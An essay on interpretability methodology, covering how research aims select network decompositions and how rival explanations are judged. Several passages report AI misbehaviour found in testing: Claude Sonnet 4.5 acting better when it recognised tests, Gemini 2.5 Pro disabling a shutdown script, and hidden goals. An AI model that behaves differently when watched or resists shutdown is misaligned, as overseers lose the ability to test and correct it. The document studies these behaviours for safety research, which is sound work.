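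The best size of part can also depend on the measure. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from whole components did better on performance (1.87 against 1.05), while circuits built from edges did better on distance (0.14 against 0.33, where lower is better). In most of the other cases, though, edges did better on both.

A research aim can also lead researchers to look for a part that isn't there. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when a model adds two numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, every method did about as well as chance. The model may store the variable in a way these methods can't find, or it may add without carrying.

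### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained why it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now starts from a practical problem in making advanced AI safe and uses whatever method solves it.

One reason for the change was that models had become more interesting to study. Some now recognise when they are being tested or resist being shut down, so researchers no longer have to rely on artificial stand-ins for such behaviour. The other reason was disappointment with existing methods. The error in SAE reconstructions persisted, and interventions are hard to interpret cleanly when networks compensate for damage. Much important behaviour also occurs over long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, where most existing techniques work poorly.

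The team thinks it wasted time on SAEs in 2024 because it judged progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, when nobody knew what a somewhat lower error would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar inputs, which turned out to be mostly false. It cut back its work on SAEs but still considers them powerful for discovering unexpected things.

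The team now requires each project to have a "North Star", meaning a goal on the way to safe AI, and a proxy task that measures progress towards that goal on today's models. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to train a hidden aim into a model and have researchers who haven't been told what it is try to find it. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning and using probes. It still allows projects driven by curiosity, but it looks for signs of success within about two weeks and wants each project to end with a prediction that others can test.

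Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it.

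Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. DeepMind's researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The right level for this question was the instructions and the model's written reasoning, so the team didn't need to divide the network.

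The team acknowledges how much its approach depends on its aims. It wants work that pays off within about ten years, and says North Stars matter less to someone who wants a general scientific understanding of networks. It doesn't think full reverse engineering should stop. The Anthropic researchers who did the Sonnet work, by contrast, use practical tasks mainly as a final check on ideas they reach by exploring. Several directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't bring out the bad behaviour, so the obvious measure of success, whether the mentions stopped, couldn't have identified the right direction.

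### Ranking explanations by more than their usefulness

A direction taken from one pair of prompts can be very useful without explaining much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose standards other than usefulness. They mention two research groups that published contradictory explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Without agreed standards, readers could only suspend judgement or follow their own tastes.

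They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and collect such virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. An accurate explanation makes the existing data probable, and a precise one rules out a lot. A fruitful explanation also fits data that became available only after it was proposed. Practical usefulness is one kind of fruitfulness, so the framework includes it as one consideration among many.

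They give formulas for most of the virtues. Co-explanation, for instance, measures how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for several observations together than for each one alone:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose that disabling an attention head stops a model from copying names and from closing brackets. One explanation is that the two abilities have separate mechanisms, each with an independent 1/2 chance of needing the head, so the chance of both failures is 1/4. Another is that the abilities share a mechanism, which has a 1/2 chance of needing the head, so the chance of both failures is 1/2. Each failure alone has a probability of 1/2 on either explanation. Dividing the chance of both failures by the product of their separate probabilities, 1/4, and taking the logarithm gives the first explanation a score of $\log_2 1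 = 0$ bits and the second a score of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The two explanations may still be equally useful to someone who only wants to stop the copying.

Another virtue of an explanation is being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve its accuracy enough to justify the added complexity. SAE explanations tend to be easy to vary, because some active latents hardly affect the model's output and a researcher can change them almost freely. Circuit explanations do well on accuracy and testable predictions. But researchers usually study circuits one task at a time, so these explanations do poorly on unification and rarely appeal to general laws.

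Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee that the model has at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the best guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computing. A good explanation should give a nearly as strong guarantee with much less computing. Nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

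The framework doesn't produce a single ranking of explanations. Accuracy and simplicity often conflict, and simplicity can be measured in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can put explanations in different orders. The virtues are also only useful for comparing answers to the same question. An account of why a model says "Astana" rather than "Tashkent" may be simpler than an account of why it says "Astana" rather than "Almaty", but that is no reason to prefer it if the question was about Almaty.

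## If purpose selects the decomposition, is the explanation still objective?

A physiologist who explains how the heart pumps by describing its valves has chosen those parts because of what she wants to know. If researchers can pick whichever parts suit them, they can seem free to pick their conclusions too.

### Does usefulness make an explanation true?

Suppose a researcher wants to control what a model says about capital cities. She finds that disabling 12 neurons weakens the model's preference for the right answer, and concludes that those neurons store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A relativist could say that if a decomposition only has to serve her purpose, this explanation is as good as any other, because disabling the neurons does what she wanted.

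Her purpose settles which question she is asking, but her answer can still be wrong, as the neurons that Yavuz studied show. They had passed several checks besides the comparison with random neurons. Their effects added up almost perfectly, and neurons chosen on one set of ten questions also weakened the model's preference by 24% on ten new ones. This last result should have raised suspicion, because neurons that held a fact about Paris shouldn't matter much to a question about Stockholm. One neuron had the largest effect on every question, even when the two answer options changed places. In the decisive test, giving the neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing.

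The researcher can still use these neurons to disrupt the model's answers, since disabling them does weaken the right answer. But the claim that they hold the fact about Paris has failed its test, regardless of what she hoped to do with them.

A subtler kind of relativism arises if researchers choose the purpose after seeing the result. If an explanation fails as an account of what the model knows, they could present it as an account of how to disrupt the model, and no experiment would ever count against any explanation. Researchers can avoid this by stating the purpose and the standard of success in advance. Yavuz wrote down definitions and decision rules before each step and listed every change made after seeing data.

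Interests can also be strong without deciding the answer. Only someone worried about AI safety would ask whether Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script out of a wish to keep running. But the model's consistent compliance after Google DeepMind clarified the prompt counts against the alarming explanation. (It doesn't exclude it completely, since a model that had recognised the test might also have complied.)

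### Rivals that share a purpose

A harder objection is that a purpose may not rule out enough explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* fixed the goal and the standards, and still found many incompatible explanations of tiny networks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports a similar problem in a language model, even though the purpose was about as specific as a purpose can be.

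The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents that include a description of the system's general logic. Mahale imagines two competent analysts who prepare such a filing for the same model with the same software, but choose different reasonable settings. The test used the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small and 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a statement about which layers dominated it and how many components it involved.

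Just under half of the combinations produced a usable circuit. Two usable circuits picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

Mahale says these two statements contradict each other, but some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The measure of success was the most influential setting. Measuring what the model loses without a circuit can identify different parts than measuring what the circuit can do alone. Fixing the measure reduced the disagreement to 59%. Size matters too, because a small selection of important edges may lie mostly in late layers even if a larger selection lies mostly in early ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, by their dominant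 layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the search results aren't purely random, but the purpose doesn't determine which circuit the analyst should report. The study covers one model and one task.

#### A comparison with physics

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares such rivals to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motions with different basic quantities. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian uses the position $x$ and the velocity $\dot{x}$, while the Hamiltonian uses the position and the momentum $p$:

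$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

The Lagrangian leads to one equation, $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. The Hamiltonian leads to two, $\dot{x} = p/m$ and $\dot{p} = -kx$, and substituting one into the other gives the Lagrangian's equation. No experiment on the spring could favour either formulation. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination when the evidence supports rival theories equally well, and they disagree about how much it should trouble scientists. These two formulations may not be rivals at all, since each translates into the other.

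Experiments could decide between many rival explanations of a network. The two readings of the XOR network, for example, gave opposite predictions for a particular swap, so trying that swap would break the tie. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to run such tests, because they can set any number inside the network to any value. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit about new data.

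#### What to do with the surplus

Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each supports prediction and control. This seems right when the explanations can be translated into each other. When they can't, accepting them all means betting that the cases where they disagree won't come up. Someone who will only use a model on sentences like the test sentences might reasonably take that bet, but a safety auditor probably shouldn't.

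Researchers could also tighten the criteria by requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify by experiment whatever it leaves out. This would be better than preferring the smallest circuit, because it would reject explanations for being wrong rather than for being long. One extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different account, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation. The stricter requirement could still leave several explanations, or none.

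A third option is to report only what the surviving explanations share. In the 75 copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found, between 57% and 82% of the edges common to all five versions of the task reappeared in every repeated search, compared with 1–2% of the edges that belonged to only one version. The shared edges are therefore much more trustworthy, but they are incomplete. On their own they recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

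Strict overlap can leave out too much when neurons are redundant. In the earlier example of 12 neurons, any four of which could change the answer, no neuron belongs to all 495 smallest sets. Yet the sets all support the claim that each neuron adds about the same amount to one sum, which must pass a threshold. That claim is more informative than any of the sets. The two rival readings of the XOR network differ on every neuron, but they also share a claim, that the first hidden layer distinguishes between zero, one and two true inputs.

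Rival decompositions sometimes also share a part. On a two-step question about *The Lion King*, Yavuz found four sets of four neurons that each changed one model's answer from Scar to Simba, and all four sets contained the same two neurons.

What the surviving explanations share also depends on which ones were considered. Makou and colleagues compared 75 circuits found with ACDC, using a threshold chosen to give circuits that worked well. They checked their main analysis with two other search methods and concluded that the circuits performed the same computation. Mahale admitted a much wider range of settings. Half of the resulting pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their edges, and the circuits' behavior showed almost no agreement beyond chance. Including a single poor explanation can eliminate a sound claim from what all the explanations share, so a report of what they share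 should also list the tests they had to pass.

### Better scores without understanding

Another objection to DeepMind's approach of judging research by proxy tasks is that researchers can improve their scores without learning how the model works. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes learning something real about how a model works from improving a chosen measure, such as a rate of deception. Yogesh argues that the second goal tends to crowd out the first because progress on it is easier to see. Methods that look inside a model also take a lot of resources, yet they have to compete with methods that don't. The research that survives is then whatever beat simple prompting, even if other research taught people more.

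The example is natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 in which one language model translates another's activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that the translator could "describe structure that is not actually present". For instance, it might write that a model suspects a test when nothing in the activation encodes this. It is also impossible to trace a phrase in the translation to a particular part of the activation. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding or to the measure.

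In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Abdelwahab Amer (2026) broadly supports DeepMind's approach but finds a gap in how it handles Goodhart's law, the problem that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal when people optimise it hard enough. DeepMind tells researchers to look regularly for weaknesses in their own proxies but, according to Abdelwahab Amer, doesn't explain how they would notice that a proxy had silently failed, or who should check.

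Others object to planning research around near-term goals at all. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. The team concedes that the objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it.

The best defence of proxy tasks is that the task can be to understand the model, as in the hidden-goal audits that Google DeepMind recommends. More generally, researchers can derive a surprising prediction from their explanation and test it. This partly answers Yogesh, but an auditor might discover a hidden goal just by asking the model clever questions, without learning the mechanism behind it. To test a claim about mechanism, the prediction has to concern the mechanism, as in the swap that counted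 against the neurons for Paris.

Abdelwahab Amer's question also has a partial answer, which is to keep a second measure that nobody is trying to optimise and investigate when the two diverge. This fails if both measures have the same weakness. In the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests it had learned to recognise had stopped working as a proxy, and researchers exposed this with a different kind of evidence, by changing the model's activations.

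### Dangers that nobody has described

The procedure for choosing parts to suit an aim starts with a phenomenon and its contrast. Some safety researchers have no phenomenon to start from, because they want to know whether a model contains any dangerous mechanism, including one nobody has thought of. Their question seems to require a complete account. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

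Average scores are a poor guide here. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million. An explanation that omits this behaviour would still be right about 99.9999% of prompts. Someone testing random prompts would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once, and more testing wouldn't help if the trigger were a phrase that never appeared in the test material. A researcher who stops dividing the network once the explanation is good enough for ordinary purposes could easily stop too soon.

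This aim restricts the choice of decomposition because the parts have to cover the whole network and the explanation has to hold in the worst case. More than one decomposition may still meet these requirements. Two accounts that each predicted everything a network does would give the same predictions about dangerous behavior, even if they divided the network differently.

Having both decompositions could help. The six separate latents for colours and shapes and the nine compound latents each describe the same objects completely. If a hidden mechanism responded only to blue squares, it would show up as a single compound latent, but as an easier-to-overlook combination of the separate latents. A mechanism that responded to anything blue would be easier to see with the separate latents.

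A complete account isn't enough either, since the full list of weights is complete but unreadable. Even with a readable account, somebody has to recognise a mechanism as dangerous. If people can describe the harmful output, they may be able to prove that a small network never produces it on a stated set of inputs, without knowing what mechanism to look for. They can't do this if their only description of the output is "anything we would regret", because that is too vague to test.

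Pluralists can therefore accept complete coverage as one aim among others, but they have no easy way to achieve it. Google DeepMind thinks that nearly complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, and the parameter decomposition of a small language model left much of its performance unexplained. Meanwhile, researchers can use tools that don't require them to specify in advance what they are looking for, such as SAEs, which have helped to uncover a hidden goal. Using several tools with different blind spots should miss less than using a single tool. Finding nothing would be somewhat reassuring, but all the tools could still have missed something.

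### What independent methods agree on

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, proposes robustness as a test for what is real that doesn't require a complete list of what is real. Something is robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it "in a variety of independent ways". For example, we can both see and feel the shape of a coin, but we can only see its colour. Seventeenth-century philosophers counted shape among the properties that really belong to objects and colour among those that depend on us. Wimsatt points out that the properties they counted as real were the ones we can detect with more than one sense.

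The same reasoning applies to Perrin's estimates of the number of molecules. If three methods are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong at once only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). But if half of each method's mistakes come from a flaw that all three share, they are all wrong at least 10% of the time.

Wimsatt warns of pseudo-robustness, where methods agree because they were never independent. Newer intelligence tests agreed with older ones partly because the designers of the newer tests had kept the questions that gave matching results. Different kinds of sparse dictionary could agree for a similar reason, since they are all trained to use few latents.

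Biologists had a related problem with the mesosome, a structure in electron microscope images of bacteria that most researchers now regard as damage from preparing the sample. Many first took it for a new part of the cell, and it appeared under a variety of treatments. But its size and number changed with the preparation method in ways they shouldn't for a real part of the cell, and by the mid-1980s researchers had recipes for producing or avoiding mesosomes. Latents that appear or disappear depending on the dictionary's size or random seed should arouse the same suspicion. Williams and colleagues want philosophy to help with this problem by separating real empirical obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme.

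Induction heads do much better. Researchers can recognise them by their attention patterns, work out what they do from their weights, and disable them to stop the copying. Automated circuit searches also find them. Makou and colleagues found that 85–100% of the mechanism formed by these heads and the previous-token heads lay in the core shared by all versions of their task. Disabling heads and searching for circuits both rely on interventions, so the methods aren't completely independent, but reading the weights requires no intervention.

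This test has to apply to a part's boundary, because any instrument that detects a neuron also detects a quarter of one. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron fails it, since nothing that an instrument measures need change a quarter of the way along the cell, and the researcher has to supply that line every time. In the fly's wing, biologists can find the line between the two cell populations by marking cells and following their descendants, and find it again by looking for a gene that is active on only one side.

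The wing's veins are just as robust, although they divide it differently. Parts from both divisions can pass Wimsatt's test, because it applies to one part or boundary at a time and doesn't require the parts that pass to form a single list without overlaps. The philosopher W. V. Quine said he preferred a desert to a crowded world of entities. Wimsatt prefers a rain forest, with many kinds of real things at many sizes, but insists that the standards for counting something as real are just as strict.

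A researcher's purpose then affects which boundaries they use, but not whether those boundaries exist. Wimsatt describes a perspective as a set of variables that matters to certain observers because of how they interact with a system. Its users know it is incomplete, but it lets them solve a particular class of problems. An anatomist and a developmental biologist can therefore choose different boundaries in the wing, and each can check that the other's boundary is there. The same could hold for a network if one researcher needed whole heads and another needed a direction spread across several of them. So far, though, researchers have checked few of the proposed latents and subspaces in a comparable way, using a method that doesn't share the assumptions behind them.
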